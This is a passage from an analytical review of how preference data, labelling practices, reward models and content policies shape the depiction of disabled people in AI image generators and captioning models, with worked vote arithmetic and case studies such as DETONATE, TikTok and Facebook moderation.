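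Hiring can narrow the range of opinion further. Xu and colleagues gave applicants a test and turned away those who agreed too little with the researchers and the other annotators. This keeps out careless workers, but it can also keep out a careful one who consistently sees something the others miss. Wu, Hao and colleagues (2023) had a better rule in *Human Preference Score v2*, because they might still hire an applicant who scored low but could adequately explain their decisions.

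The annotators had to rank an attractive, well-formed image above a distorted one, even if the distorted image matched the prompt better. In one example, the prompt was "A cat with two horns on its head". The preferred picture had elf-like ears instead of horns, because the alternative was blurred and badly malformed. Under the same rule, a polished picture of a cook with no sign of blindness would rank above a clumsy picture of a cook with a bent white cane. Generators tend to draw unfamiliar objects badly, so a rule that puts quality first will sometimes remove the objects that show a disability.

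Wu and colleagues collected 798,090 choices but didn't record which annotator made which choice. In most of the training data, a single person ranked each group of four images. They acknowledge that when people choose differently, it is usually hard to tell whether the cause is noise or a real difference in standards. This is a serious gap for disability, because if nine annotators ignore a blindfold and one objects, the data contain one odd vote and nobody can check whether the person who cast it was blind.

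The task itself also keeps some people out. Many blind people can't pick the better of two pictures without a good description of both, so they are among the least likely to vote on how the blind cook should look, even on a site open to everyone.

Newer research still uses these votes. *Towards General Preference Alignment* (2026) trains on the first version of Pick-a-Pic, and *FestDPO* (2026) uses the second, with 851,293 pairs of images from Stable Diffusion 2.1 and other models of that period. The 5 million Arena votes that Ban and colleagues used are more recent, but they also come from whoever happened to visit a website. Reusing an old collection saves money and makes results comparable, but the 2026 studies still lack any facts that nobody recorded in 2023.

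*Personalize at Test Time* (2026) makes better use of what Pick-a-Pic did record. It models the preferences of each of the 631 users with the most votes separately, and tests the predictions on 50 held-back pairs per user. A disabled user with a long enough history might get better pictures this way without having to disclose their disability. But personal settings change only what that user sees. An advertiser who prefers pictures with blindfolds would still get them, and the public would see them in the advertisement.

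### How ninety annotators outvote ten

Suppose a developer shows 100 annotators two of the earlier pictures. Picture A shows the cook finding the right setting by the raised dots on the stove's dial, and picture B shows the cook in a blindfold. Nine of the ten disabled annotators prefer A, as do 27 of the other 90. The remaining 64 annotators choose B because they can tell at a glance that the cook is meant to be blind. The numbers are invented, but groups of annotators do sometimes differ in this way.

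| Annotators | Number | Prefer A | Prefer B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disabled | 10 | 9 | 1 |
| Not disabled | 90 | 27 | 63 |
| All | 100 | 36 | 64 |

A gets 36% of the votes. Putting 0.36 into the Bradley–Terry formula and solving for the difference in scores gives:

r(A) − r(B) = ln(0.36 / 0.64) ≈ −0.58

B becomes the chosen image and A the rejected one. The disabled annotators alone would have produced a difference of ln(0.9 / 0.1), or about +2.2, a strong preference for A, and the other annotators alone about −0.85. The combined figure of −0.58 does not show this split. It would be the same if 100 similar people had found the two pictures nearly equal and leaned slightly towards B.

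Few projects can afford 100 opinions on each pair. If one random annotator decides, A wins 36% of the time. With a majority vote of three annotators, A's chance is 3 × 0.36² × 0.64 + 0.36³, or about 30%. With eleven, it falls to about 17%. Developers normally add annotators to make labels more reliable, and here the extra annotators do so by making A lose more often.

How the developer records the votes also affects the scorer. If every vote goes into training, the scorer can learn that about a third of people prefer A. If the developer first reduces the votes to a majority label, the training data are the same as if all 100 annotators had chosen B.

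Later steps can turn a modest lead among annotators into near-total exclusion of the less popular depiction. A scorer might rank every picture like B above every picture like A, and a developer might generate 64 candidates and show the user only the one with the highest score. Even if only one candidate in ten has a blindfold, the chance that none of the 64 does is 0.9⁶⁴, or about 0.1%. The user will almost always get the blindfold, although 36 of the 100 annotators voted against it.

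DPO can have a similar effect. In theory, training that fits the votes perfectly multiplies the odds of drawing A rather than B by exp(−0.58 / β). At β = 1, the odds fall to a little over half their original value. At β = 0.1, which lets the generator move much further from its starting point, they fall to about one three-hundredth. β has different units in the version for images, so these values illustrate the effect and are not recommended settings. An engineer who tunes β for sharper pictures also changes, probably without knowing it, how much of a minority's preference remains in the generator's output.

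How much more would the disabled annotators' votes have to count for A to win? If w is their share of the total weight, A wins when:

0.9w + 0.3(1 − w) > 0.5

This simplifies to w > 1/3. The ten disabled annotators currently hold a tenth of the weight, so each of their votes would have to count more than 4.5 times as much as anyone else's. The developer could instead increase the number of disabled annotators from ten to more than 45 while keeping the other 90. Recruiting disabled people in proportion to their share of the population would be enough only if that share were above a third.

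Whether to weight the votes depends on what the developer wants to learn. If the aim is to find out what most users like, weighting does rig the vote, as some people will object, and the unweighted 36% is the right answer. But which picture shows how a blind person might cook is partly a question of fact, and people who have never cooked without sight may know little about it. A developer who treats users' preferences as answers to that question makes an error that more data won't fix.

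Adding a note to the question might also be easier than changing the weights. Suppose a short note explains that blind people don't wear blindfolds to cook, and the share of non-disabled annotators who prefer A rises from 30% to 45%. A would then need disabled annotators to carry only a ninth of the weight, barely more than the tenth they already have. This works only if somebody has already identified the fault, can explain it in a sentence, and writes the note.

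### Pairs made from hate speech

Prasad and colleagues built DETONATE, a collection of about 100,000 pairs of chosen and rejected images that deliberately covers disability, along with race and gender. General collections of votes include disability only by chance. DETONATE is meant to train generators to avoid hateful images and to test whether the training has worked.

The prompts came from existing collections of hateful posts on public platforms, which were searched for keywords. The disability keywords include several slurs and words such as "crazy", "worthless" and "vegetable". About 25,000 posts became prompts, and Stable Diffusion XL, Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large and Midjourney produced ten images for each. Two models from the LLaVA family, which answer questions about pictures, checked every image. For disability, the questions asked whether the image expressed hate toward disabled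 people in general, blind people, deaf people, or people who use aids such as canes, guide dogs and hearing aids. Two human annotators also judged the images. For each prompt, an image labelled non-hateful became the chosen image and one labelled hateful became the rejected image.

The reported totals don't add up. One pair for each of 25,000 prompts would make 25,000 pairs, not 100,000, and the appendix refers to four categories of about 25,000 pairs but names only three. The researchers also describe testing on 25,000 "held-out" prompts, but the whole collection contains only 25,000. These may be writing errors, but anyone who plans to train on DETONATE should count the pairs and check that the training and test prompts don't overlap.

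People often use disability slurs as general insults, so searching for slurs can turn up prompts that aren't about disabled people. The paper lists ten sample prompts under "disability", and most direct the slur at women, a video clip or an opponent in an argument. Only one seems to describe a disabled person. A generator is unlikely to depict disability when a prompt uses the slur only as an insult, so the disability portion of DETONATE may contain far fewer depictions of disabled people than its size suggests.

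The most important limit is the definition of hate. Prasad and colleagues separate "explicit" hate, which a viewer can recognise without reading the prompt, from "implicit" hate, which depends on the prompt. They label only the explicit kind, because viewers can agree about a picture that openly mocks someone. But the stereotypes that audits keep finding are rarely hateful in this sense. A reasonable annotator would not say that a picture of a sad old man alone in a manual wheelchair, or of a blind cook in a blindfold, expresses hate toward disabled people.

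That answer would make the picture eligible to be the *chosen* image. DETONATE's labels contain no category for a picture that is meant to be harmless but is wrong or demeaning in effect, so a stereotype can be the chosen image when it is paired with an openly hateful one. Training on such a pair would still make the generator less hateful, but it could also make it more likely to produce the sad man in the wheelchair.

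The human and machine labels agreed closely, with a kappa of 0.86, and the two human annotators reached about 0.89 with each other. People and models therefore applied the same narrow definition in nearly the same way, but this doesn't show that the definition covers what disabled people object to, because two annotators who both overlook a stereotype will still agree. The researchers also kept only the images on which everyone agreed, which removed the disputed cases where a disabled annotator's view might have mattered most. The annotation appendix includes the questions and the kappas but not the identities of the two human annotators, so it is unknown whether either was disabled.

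The training worked by the researchers' own measures. An automatic toxicity score for Stable Diffusion XL fell from 0.31 to 0.19 with the ordinary image version of DPO, and to 0.12 with the team's best variant. The researchers also report that safe and unsafe images were better separated inside the model for disability. This second measure depends on the same labels, so a model can score well by learning to distinguish open hate from everything else.

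As a side effect of training, the generator put blocks of blue over parts of a few images made from very toxic prompts. Prasad and colleagues regard this as a safety mechanism that the model learned by itself. The blocks may well be better than what they cover. But the generator has learned to cover something up rather than draw it respectfully, so if the covered figure is a disabled person, the block hides the person along with the insult.

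### When the preferred caption leaves disability out

An experiment with captions shows how training pairs could teach erasure more directly. *Auditing Disability Representation in Vision-Language Models* used an AI judge to compare captions produced with and without a mention of disability in the prompt, then used DPO to try to fix the problems this revealed.

For each of 1,045 photographs showing one person, the researchers generated a neutral caption and one that took disability into account. If the judge found speculation, a stereotype or pity in the second caption, the neutral caption was marked as preferred and the other as rejected. The researchers then trained two small captioning models on these pairs. Unsupported speculation fell substantially in both models, and stereotypes and pitying language disappeared from the test results.

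There is a good case for preferring the neutral captions. The researchers introduced disability only through the prompt, so the photographs didn't have to show it. In one example, a person works at a desk in a tidy office. When the prompt said the person may have a mental health condition, a model's caption described them as withdrawn and tense, and suggested they might be "struggling internally". The caption that left this out was more accurate. The paper also draws on disability rights and journalism standards for the principle that captions shouldn't mention a disability unless it is visible or necessary for understanding the scene. Leaving a disability out of a caption such as "an accountant at her desk" doesn't necessarily erase the person.

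A caption written without disability in mind can be preferred over one that takes it into account, but never the other way around. No pair teaches the model that "a woman with a white cane crossing the road" is better than "a woman crossing the road" when the cane is plainly visible. A model could therefore reduce its penalty either by not speculating, as the researchers intended, or by avoiding disability altogether.

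The tests might not reveal which of these the model had learned. The judge's instructions state that mentioning disability is not biased in itself, which guards against the crudest mistake. But the judge works without the photograph and checks for bad things that the second caption has added, so it can't detect that a caption has left out a visible cane. The researchers name pictures with visible signs of disability, such as assistive technology, as a direction for future work. Testing the model on such pictures would settle which it had learned.

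It is also unclear whether the people who checked the judge had lived experience of disability. The paper's abstract describes annotators "with lived experience of disability", but its appendix describes two people who checked 120 captions about vision impairment. One had worked with accessibility technologies, and the other was a sighted specialist in language software. Working with accessibility technologies is useful experience, but it isn't the same as being disabled. The two agreed well with each other and fairly well with the judge, but they applied the judge's own criteria, which don't include omission.

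A milder remedy reduced unsupported speculation nearly as much in some models. When the researchers asked for a factual and neutral description without assumptions or stereotypes, while still mentioning the disability, the share of Gemini 2.5 Flash's captions with such speculation fell from 41% to 1%. For Gemma 3 4B, a smaller model, the share fell from 94% to 32%, so the instruction was not enough for every model. But the Gemini result shows that a model can drop the speculation without being trained to prefer captions written as if disability had never come up.

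The same danger exists for pictures. Suppose a developer collects 1,000 pairs in which the rejected image is a bad depiction of a blind person. In 900 of them the chosen image shows a person with no sign of blindness, and in 100 it shows a blind person portrayed well. A scorer that marked down every sign of blindness, without distinguishing good portrayals from bad, would get the 900 right and about half of the rest by chance, for an accuracy of about 95%. Despite that high accuracy, using the scorer would remove blind people from the pictures.

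The chosen and rejected images in a pair should differ in the fault and in little else. Suppose the rejected image shows a blind cook wearing a blindfold. If the chosen image shows a blind cook reading a dial by touch, blindness appears in both, and the scorer can't use it to tell them apart. If the chosen image shows a cook with no sign of blindness, the scorer may learn to avoid blindfolds or to avoid blind people. A developer can check for this problem before training by counting how often disability appears among the chosen images and among the rejected ones. If the counts are far apart, the collection needs more pairs in which a good depiction of disability is chosen.

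## Whether the label depends on who gives it

The vote in which ninety annotators outvoted ten disabled ones was an invented example. If disabled and non-disabled people preferred the same pictures, it would hardly matter who labelled them. No published experiment appears to have shown both groups the same generated images and tested whether their judgments differ by more than chance. The available evidence is a rough comparison of the two groups' judgments of images, a better comparison of their judgments of written comments, and several studies of groups defined by region, gender, ethnicity or age.

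### A rough comparison on images

The comparison on images is a by-product of the experiment in which Mack and colleagues tried to help people recognise stereotypes. They recruited 103 people in the United States through Prolific, of whom 35 said they were disabled, 65 said they were not, and three preferred not to say. Participants imagined preparing a presentation about disabled people and rated ten DALL·E 3 pictures from 1 to 7 on how likely they were to use each picture and how well it represented the person. Eight of the ten contained one of four kinds of stereotype: pity, extraordinary powers, medical settings or death, and assistive devices drawn or used wrongly.

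Disabled participants tended to rate the stereotyped pictures lower than non-disabled participants did. Both groups gave their highest ratings to the pictures without stereotypes. The researchers considered the sample too small to test the difference statistically, so it is only weak evidence that the groups differ.

The 35 disabled participants also had very different kinds of knowledge. Most were neurodivergent or had a mental or physical health condition, four had a mobility disability, and only one was blind or visually impaired. Two disabled participants first rated a picture of a blind person in a blindfold 7 out of 7 for likelihood of use, then 1 when they rated it again. At least one of the two was not blind. Someone with ADHD has no special reason to know how blind people live, so a developer who wants that knowledge has to recruit people with the disability in the picture.

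People sometimes disagreed with the list of stereotypes because of their own experience of a condition. The researchers had classed a picture of a weary woman at a post office as pitying, but a participant with chronic fatigue liked it because on some days such an errand felt impossible to her. An interviewee with post-traumatic stress disorder rejected a picture that looked too peaceful and kept trying until she got one showing anger and stress. An AI model then flagged her images as pitying, and she disagreed. In both cases the person with the condition seems to be the better judge, at least of whether the picture matches her own life.

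### Teaching raters what to look for

If non-disabled raters mainly lack knowledge, a developer could teach them. Mack and colleagues tested this by randomly assigning participants to four groups after the first round of ratings. One group read a page explaining the four stereotypes with examples. Another saw comments from an AI model, GPT-4o-mini, under each picture. A third got both, and the last got neither. Everyone then rated the same ten pictures again.

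The page made people less willing to use the stereotyped pictures. Their average willingness rating fell by 0.6 points in both groups, from 3.8 to 3.2 among those who saw only the page and from 4.2 to 3.6 among those who also saw the AI comments. Ratings of how well the pictures represented disabled people didn't fall by a statistically significant amount. The AI comments had no significant effect on either rating.

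Participants' written remarks suggest that the page taught some of them to spot stereotypes they had missed. But participants didn't have to name the stereotypes in a picture, so the experiment did not measure that skill directly. Some may also have lowered their ratings because they had just read that stereotypes were bad and guessed what the researchers wanted.

People who read the page became less confident in their own judgments, perhaps because they realised how much there was to know. A developer therefore shouldn't give extra weight to confident raters. Tian and colleagues also found no significant link between their raters' self-reported confidence and agreement.

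The AI comments were often wrong. Of the 40 images that contained a stereotype, the model missed every stereotype in 17, or about 43%. It also wrongly flagged two of the ten clean images, or 20%. The researchers report these rates as 34% and 4%, which understates them because they are shares of all 50 images in the study.

When GPT-4o-mini was wrong, participants changed their ratings to match it about half the time (50.7% when it flagged a picture without stereotypes and 54.5% when it missed a stereotype). Some of those changes might have happened without the model's comments, since everyone was reconsidering their answers. But one participant said she had raised a rating because the AI found no stereotypes, even though she knew it could make mistakes. GPT-4o-mini is an old model, and a newer one might make fewer errors. People might also trust a newer model more, which would make its remaining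 errors harder to catch.

Some participants recognised a stereotype and still wanted the picture. Most wanted the person to "look" disabled, and for a few that was enough. One non-disabled participant wrote that "the wheel chair was all I needed to make my decision". Among the pictures without stereotypes, participants gave the lowest ratings to one of a person with bipolar disorder at a grocery store, mainly because the person didn't look disabled enough. Others thought a picture had to show suffering or a need for help. In a second study, one of the ten interviewees objected to a picture of a disabled man working alone at a computer as unrealistic.

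The last man's belief is false, so teaching can correct it. Teaching helps less with someone who understands the stereotype and uses it anyway because the audience will recognise it. The task may have encouraged this, since a presentation about disabled people needs pictures that show the disability. The same participants might have accepted the person at the grocery store in an advertisement for groceries. A label therefore depends on what the rater thinks the picture is for, and few labelling projects tell raters the purpose.

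A generator can also make users doubt what they know. One interviewee once had a blind client who put a finger inside a glass to feel when it was full. The interviewee asked a generator for a blind woman pouring milk this way, and none of the five pictures she got showed the technique. "Maybe it's not a thing," she concluded. She had been right about the technique, but afterwards she might well have marked a correct picture of it as wrong.

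### Disabled people's judgments of written comments

The best direct comparison of disabled and non-disabled raters uses text. In *Cold, Calculated, and Condescending*, Phutane, Seelam and Vashistha (2024) collected 200 comments, mostly from social media, and classed 175 as ableist (prejudiced against disabled people) and 25 as harmless. They asked 130 disabled people, 60 non-disabled people and four AI models to rate how ableist the comments were on a scale from 1 to 10. Each person rated up to ten comments.

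| Rater | Ableist comments | Other comments |
|---|---|---|
| Disabled people | 7.15 | 2.23 |
| Non-disabled people | 6.19 | 2.25 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 7.73 | 2.61 |
| Gemini Flash | 5.49 | 1.78 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 8.23 | 3.62 |
| Llama 3.1 | 7.34 | 3.21 |

Disabled people rated the ableist comments about one point higher than non-disabled people did, but the two groups gave the harmless comments nearly the same score. So the disabled raters distinguished more sharply between the two kinds of comment, rather than simply being harsher or quicker to take offence.

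Gemini rated the ableist comments as less ableist than disabled people did, while Claude rated them as more ableist. Claude and Llama also overrated the harmless comments. One comment pointed out that a word for people with dwarfism is a slur. Disabled people gave it 1.33 for ableism, but Claude gave it 6.6 and Llama 6.0, apparently because it contained the slur. Rizvi, Strickland and colleagues (2025) found the same weakness in *Beyond Keywords*, a study of ableism towards autistic people. Four language models tended to match keywords, while human annotators considered the context and who was speaking.

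The largest gaps came from comments meant kindly. For toxicity, a separate rating of how rude or hostile a comment is, disabled people gave "You should consider it a gift, autism makes you smart" an average of 9.67, while GPT-4 gave it 3.80.

If the pattern holds for pictures, disabled and non-disabled raters would agree about open mockery, the kind of hate that DETONATE labels, but disagree about pictures of disabled people as inspiring heroes, which its labels don't cover.

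The size of the gap is less likely to carry over to pictures. The researchers found many of the comments by searching for posts in which disabled people had complained about ableism, so an ordinary batch of pictures would contain fewer clear cases. A picture of a tired woman at a post office also lacks the author and target that a comment has, which may make it harder to agree on whether it is offensive. But the gap could be wider for factual errors, because many people have never looked closely at a cane.

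### Region, gender, ethnicity and age

Studies of other groups show that raters' backgrounds can change image labels too, but they can't show how large the effect is for disability.

For *Towards Geographic Inclusion in the Evaluation of Text-to-Image Models* (2024), Hall, Bell and colleagues collected over 65,000 annotations from people in Africa, Europe and Southeast Asia. The images showed six kinds of object, including cars, cooking pots and shopfronts. Some were real photographs, and others came from two generators that are now obsolete. One person in each region judged each image and was asked, among other things, which regions had objects or backgrounds like those shown.

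People from outside a region often accepted exaggerated images of it that people living there did not. Outsiders thought simple cooking pots represented Southeast Asia and rudimentary buildings represented Africa. Insiders were more likely to accept a bag or street with nothing distinctive about it. The pattern resembles the invented vote, in which most people chose the blindfold. But the evidence for the finding about stereotypes is mainly examples, and the differences between insiders and outsiders were mixed across all the generated images. Each image also had only one rater per region, which makes regional views hard to separate from personal ones.

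*Whose View of Safety?* (Rastogi, Teh and colleagues, 2025) presents a larger set of ratings, this time of harm. Its dataset, DIVE, contains 1,000 pairs of a prompt and a generated image. The researchers recruited 637 people in the United States and Britain, in roughly equal numbers from 30 combinations of gender, age group and ethnicity. Between 20 and 30 people rated each pair on a five-point scale, once for how harmful they found it themselves and once for how harmful they thought others would find it.

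The average differences between groups were small. For similar images and raters with similar backgrounds, a randomly chosen woman's rating had a 0.55 probability of being higher than a randomly chosen man's, where 0.5 would mean no difference. The probability was 0.57 for Black raters compared with White raters, and 0.503 for the youngest group compared with the oldest. When raters judged how others would feel, the probabilities for gender and ethnicity fell to 0.52 and 0.53. Raters evidently knew something about views they didn't share, so asking them how others would react may recover part of what a narrow group of raters would miss.

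Small average differences can still change a decision. Rastogi and colleagues simulated a typical safety check, in which five people rate an image and their average rating decides whether it passes. They drew five raters from one group and five from everyone else, and repeated this 100 times. Among the 450 pairs chosen to represent bias, panels of South Asian, Latino or Black raters would each probably have flagged 24 to 28 pairs (about 5% or 6%) that panels of the other raters would have passed. The share would probably be lower for ordinary images, because the researchers had chosen images that divided earlier raters. But even at a much lower rate, a service that generates billions of images a week would produce many such cases.

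DIVE contains almost nothing about disability. The researchers didn't recruit raters by disability, and only ten of the 1,000 prompts contain a word related to it. But their results do suggest caution about having an AI model stand in for members of a group. They told a small model, Gemma, to rate the images as a person of a given gender, age and ethnicity. Its ratings correlated at about 0.23 with those of real people from the group, where 1 would mean that both ranked the images identically. This was better than the 0.02 without the instruction, but still far too weak for the model to replace human raters. A larger model may do better, and a developer could check by comparing its ratings with those of disabled people before relying on it.

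### Why agreement can mean a shared mistake

If labels depend on the rater, disagreement between raters is informative, but most labelling projects try to remove it. *The Consensus Trap* (Munir, Mah and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 346 papers on how people label data. Projects commonly choose annotators for speed, past accuracy and how rarely they disagree with others, then treat any remaining disagreement as noise. Workers learn to give the answer they think the client wants, because a rejected answer can cost them money. When asked to check a machine-suggested label, they tend to confirm it if it looks plausible. All of this raises agreement without adding information about the pictures.

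The formula for kappa is:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

When two members of Mack's team checked images for medical stereotypes, they agreed on 90% of them, but their kappa was only 0.37. These figures imply that they would have agreed on about 84% by chance, probably because both said "no" to most images. Kappa corrects for chance agreement but, as with DETONATE's labels, it can't detect a mistake that both people make.

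Suppose two sighted raters judge 100 pictures of blind people. Half show people wearing blindfolds, and half show people using canes or working by touch. Both raters think a blindfold is the proper way to show blindness, so they label the first 50 pictures good and the other 50 bad. Their kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance, is 1, even though every label is wrong. If a third rater, whose mother is blind, gave the opposite label each time, a quality check based on agreement would flag her as careless.

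For *IMPLICIT-Bench*, Dai, Liu and colleagues (2026) asked 13 people to rate how strongly generated images reflected various stereotypes. They removed one person because that person's ratings had an average correlation of about 0.3 with everyone else's, below the minimum of 0.4 they had set in advance. That person may well have been clicking at random, but a low correlation alone can't show it.

The remaining twelve raters, all student volunteers from the researchers' own group, agreed much less about disability than about gender, scoring 0.37 and 0.65 on a scale similar to kappa. Only three of the 100 cases they rated concerned disability, so the disability score could easily change with three different cases. It may also be low because the benchmark's disability prompts include autism, which a picture can rarely show.

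Developers do need to catch careless raters, and DIVE used a better way to do it. It mixed in a few images that nobody could reasonably call harmful, such as a photo of a dog, and looked for people who got those wrong. This tests attention without penalising unusual opinions about the difficult images. A project on disability could likewise ask raters whether there is a dog in the picture, while leaving them free to disagree about the blindfold.

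Another option is to ask raters how their background affects their judgment. *Label from Somewhere* (Arzberger, Offerman and colleagues, 2026) asked 30 crowd workers to rate the fairness of a job advertisement and a skincare advertisement, mark the passages that influenced them, and say which parts of their background mattered. One worker admitted having no first-hand understanding of disability and wrote, "I tend to overlook those needs." Another first called the job advertisement very fair, then noticed that its requirement for native English speakers would exclude fluent non-native speakers.

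The study had no comparison group, so it can't show how often reflection changes a label. It was also slow, with workers taking 32 minutes on average to give two ratings, which cost about £4.80 per worker at £9 an hour. Some found it painful to revisit old experiences, and others wrote almost nothing. A disabled worker would also have to disclose a disability to an unknown client. Asking for reasons only when raters disagree, and making the personal questions optional, would reduce both the expense and the personal burden on workers.

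### Who is able to do the rating

Recruitment rules and software can exclude disabled people before anyone asks for their opinion. Mack and colleagues accepted only people who could view images comfortably, because their study was about spotting stereotypes by sight. Phutane and colleagues recruited through the same website, and 55 of the 170 disabled people in their study were blind or had low vision. The two samples aren't directly comparable, because Phutane and colleagues looked specifically for disabled participants, but their study shows that blind people do this kind of work when the material is text.

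Other barriers are unrelated to sight. DIVE's raters needed at least a technical or community college education, which would exclude many people with intellectual disabilities. When the team reviewed raters who had finished unusually fast, it treated quick answers broken up by long pauses as a sign of poor work, though someone with pain or fatigue may work that way. Arzberger and colleagues asked workers to drag labels onto passages of text, which is difficult for many people who have a tremor or use only a keyboard. These choices all had ordinary reasons, and most are easy to change. A tool can offer a menu as an alternative to dragging, and instructions can be shorter and plainer.

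A blind rater has to rely on a description of the image, and the description affects the rating. *Measuring Preferred Representation in AI-generated Images with Community Scorers* (2026) includes ratings for a blind and low-vision community, and its rating screen shows a prompt, an image, a scale and a box for optional comments.

A sighted person who doesn't know why the cook is touching the raised dots on the dial might describe the picture as "a man with his hand on a stove". A blind rater, who would understand the dots, would then never learn about the detail that makes the picture good. A description can also leave out a mistake. Someone who writes "a blind man with a white cane" may not have noticed that the cane stops at his knees.

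An AI model could write the descriptions more cheaply, but it might include guesses about the person's feelings, as models did in the captioning experiment. A blind rater who reads that the cook looks lonely may reject the picture as pitying even if the picture doesn't show loneliness. The community project's screen collects a single overall score, which can't show whether the rater objected to the picture or to the description.

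No published study appears to have measured how much ratings of disability pictures change when people rate from a description instead of the picture itself. In a simple experiment, disabled people who can see the pictures could rate half of them directly and half from descriptions alone, and researchers could compare the scores. Some participants would also need to rate the same picture twice in the same way, since one person's ratings may change from week to week.

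Until someone does this, a project can at least let blind raters ask questions, such as "Where is his other hand?" or "How long is the cane?" The answers may reveal details that the first description missed. The project can also store the description and the answers with each rating, so that anyone who later trains a model on the scores can check what the rater was told.

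## Rejection rules written by companies and by disability specialists

A rule specifies the fault in advance, whereas a vote or a rating leaves the developer to guess what was wrong with a rejected picture. Someone writes down a category, such as "a blind person wearing a blindfold", a person or a model checks each picture against it, and the system blocks any picture that matches. Rules suit faults that most people overlook, because a rule applies even if most annotators like the picture. Anyone who disagrees with a rule can also point to the exact wording they dispute.

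But the people who write a rule rarely apply it themselves, and a mistake at either stage can keep disabled people from being shown. This happened at two social media companies before image generators came into wide use. Their rules covered videos and photographs of real people, but image generator companies now enforce their own rules in much the same way.

### Two rules that hid disabled people

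In 2019 the German news site netzpolitik.org obtained some of TikTok's instructions to its moderators. According to its report, *TikTok curbed reach for people with disabilities*, moderators had to mark videos of disabled people as "Risk 4", which made them visible only in the country where they were uploaded. For someone in Germany, this cut the potential audience from about a billion people to 5.5 million. If TikTok considered a user especially vulnerable, the system also stopped recommending their videos in the feed that users see when they open the app, once a video had passed a certain number of views.

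The examples in this stricter category were autism, Down's syndrome and facial disfigurement. Moderators had about half a minute per video to decide who belonged in it, and nobody can reliably recognise autism from a 15-second clip. They probably applied the rule to people who looked disabled or said they were. TikTok also kept a list of 24 "special users", some of whom had used the hashtag #disability or called themselves autistic in their profiles.

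TikTok said it had wanted to protect these users from bullying. Constantin Grosch of the disability organisation AbilityWatch replied that such measures should restrict the bullying rather than its victims. A TikTok source said staff had repeatedly raised the problem but that decision-makers in China had dismissed it. TikTok admitted to the restrictions, as The Guardian's *TikTok admits censoring certain users' videos to stop bullying* (2019) reported, and said it had replaced the rules. It didn't answer when netzpolitik.org asked whether it had consulted disabled people's organisations.

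The category itself was the problem, because a video fell into it just by showing a disabled person. An image company would make the same mistake if it refused to draw people with Down's syndrome because some users might mock the results.

Facebook misapplied a sensible rule. The company banned advertisements for medical devices, partly to protect users from false medical claims. Vanessa Friedman described one consequence in The New York Times' *Why Is Facebook Rejecting These Fashion Ads?* (2021). Maura Horton, who sells clothes designed for disabled people, submitted four sets of advertisements for trousers over three months. Each set included an advertisement showing a standing woman in trousers cut for standing and another showing a wheelchair user in trousers cut for sitting. Facebook approved the first and rejected the second all four times, apparently because its software identified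 the wheelchair as the product.

Facebook took about ten days to acknowledge each mistaken rejection, and a successful appeal didn't prevent the next one. Facebook also didn't tell sellers which word or part of the picture had broken the rule. Abilitee Adaptive, which made brightly coloured covers for ostomy bags, resubmitted some products five times with different wording and eventually stopped advertising there. Facebook apologised and restored several listings. But a company that measures its mistakes by counting successful appeals will miss sellers who give up, as Abilitee did.

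People who use image generators are in a weaker position than these sellers. Horton could compare the advertisement Facebook approved with the one it rejected, but when an output filter blocks a generated picture, the user never sees it and can't tell whether the filter misidentified a wheelchair.

### What image companies forbid

OpenAI released a new image generator in ChatGPT in March 2025. Joanne Jang, who led the company's work on model behaviour, wrote in *Thoughts on setting policy for new AI capabilities* that "AI lab employees should not be the arbiters" of what people may create. Her team had asked whether its discomfort with an image came from personal opinion or a risk of real-world harm. The model had previously refused requests such as making a person in a photograph heavier, which implied that being heavy was offensive. Refusing to put a person in a wheelchair would likewise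 imply that disability is offensive.

This is a good argument against squeamish refusals, but it still leaves the company's staff to decide what counts as real-world harm. One picture of a blind cook in a blindfold may hurt nobody, but thousands of similar pictures do damage, and a policy based on the harm from a single request will tend to miss it.

Jang also described an opt-out list for people who didn't want the model to depict them. That works for a famous actor, who can decide for herself, but nobody can make that decision for all blind people. Adding "blind people" to the list would also erase them from the model's images.

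Companies' current rules differ in whether they mention disability. Adobe (2026) forbids "hateful or highly offensive content" that attacks or dehumanises a group because of "serious disease or disability", among other things. OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026), in force since 20 November, ban threats and harassment but don't mention disability. Google's *Generative AI-Prohibited Use Policy* also bans hate speech, bullying and insults.

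OpenAI's policies also forbid stigmatising the body type or appearance of minors, but not of adults. OpenAI said in *Creating images and videos in line with our policies* (2025) that it removed "stigmatization of body types" from the feed of Sora, its video app, and it did not limit this rule to minors. Sora has been unavailable since April 2026, according to a notice on OpenAI's *Sora 2 is here* (2025).

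Rules on other subjects can affect disabled people by accident, as Facebook's did. Midjourney's *Community Guidelines* ban content that is derogatory to a community, but they also ban gore, including "mutilated bodies" and "severed limbs". An earlier version listed "deformed bodies" instead of "mutilated bodies", and many people would call a curved spine or a limb difference deformed. The new wording is better, but software might still mistake a picture of an amputee on a beach for a picture of an injury. Nobody appears to have tested whether it does.

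The risk matters because software does much of the enforcement. OpenAI's *Transparency & content moderation* (2026) lists classifiers, reasoning models and blocklists alongside human review.

These policies mostly govern what users do. Someone who types "a blind person cooking" and gets a picture of a cook in a blindfold hasn't harassed or dehumanised anyone, so they haven't broken any rule. To reject that picture, a company needs a rule about blindfolds, written by someone who knows enough about blindness.

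### Twelve harms, defined by specialists

Xu, Thieme and colleagues (2026) produced rules of this kind in *Harm is not Universal* for two groups, people who are blind or have low vision and people with dwarfism. This Microsoft team is separate from the team that built ImageReward. The Microsoft team's disability specialists were human–computer interaction researchers who had long worked with these communities through an international charity. The paper doesn't say whether any of them were disabled.

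The specialists tried several generators, including versions of DALL·E, FLUX, Imagen and Stable Diffusion, and noted which faults recurred. They grouped the faults into draft definitions and turned these into guidelines, with six harms for each community. Two disability organisations then checked and refined the guidelines.

The team generated 2,400 images, half for each community, from everyday prompts that community members had written. It used GPT-Image-1, Imagen 4 Ultra and Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large Turbo, the first two of which now have successors. Five specialists marked every harm they saw, and a single harm made an image "unsafe". Before dividing up the work, three of them labelled the same 100 images per community to test their agreement. The table shows their agreement on each harm, measured by kappa.

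| Blind or low-vision people | Kappa | People with dwarfism | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anatomically impossible bodies | 0.41 | No people in the picture | – |
| Deformed, robotic or metallic eyes | – | Nobody with dwarfism in the picture | 0.91 |
| Blindfolds and other out-of-context eye coverings | 0.80 | Adults who look like children | 0.22 |
| Walking sticks used to find the way | 0.00 | Magical or fantasy characters | – |
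| White canes held or placed wrongly | 0.76 | Costumes, or entertainment for non-disabled people | – |
| Braille items that nobody could read by touch | 0.69 | Women or children with beards | – |
| **Any harm** | **0.65** | **Any harm** | **0.97** |

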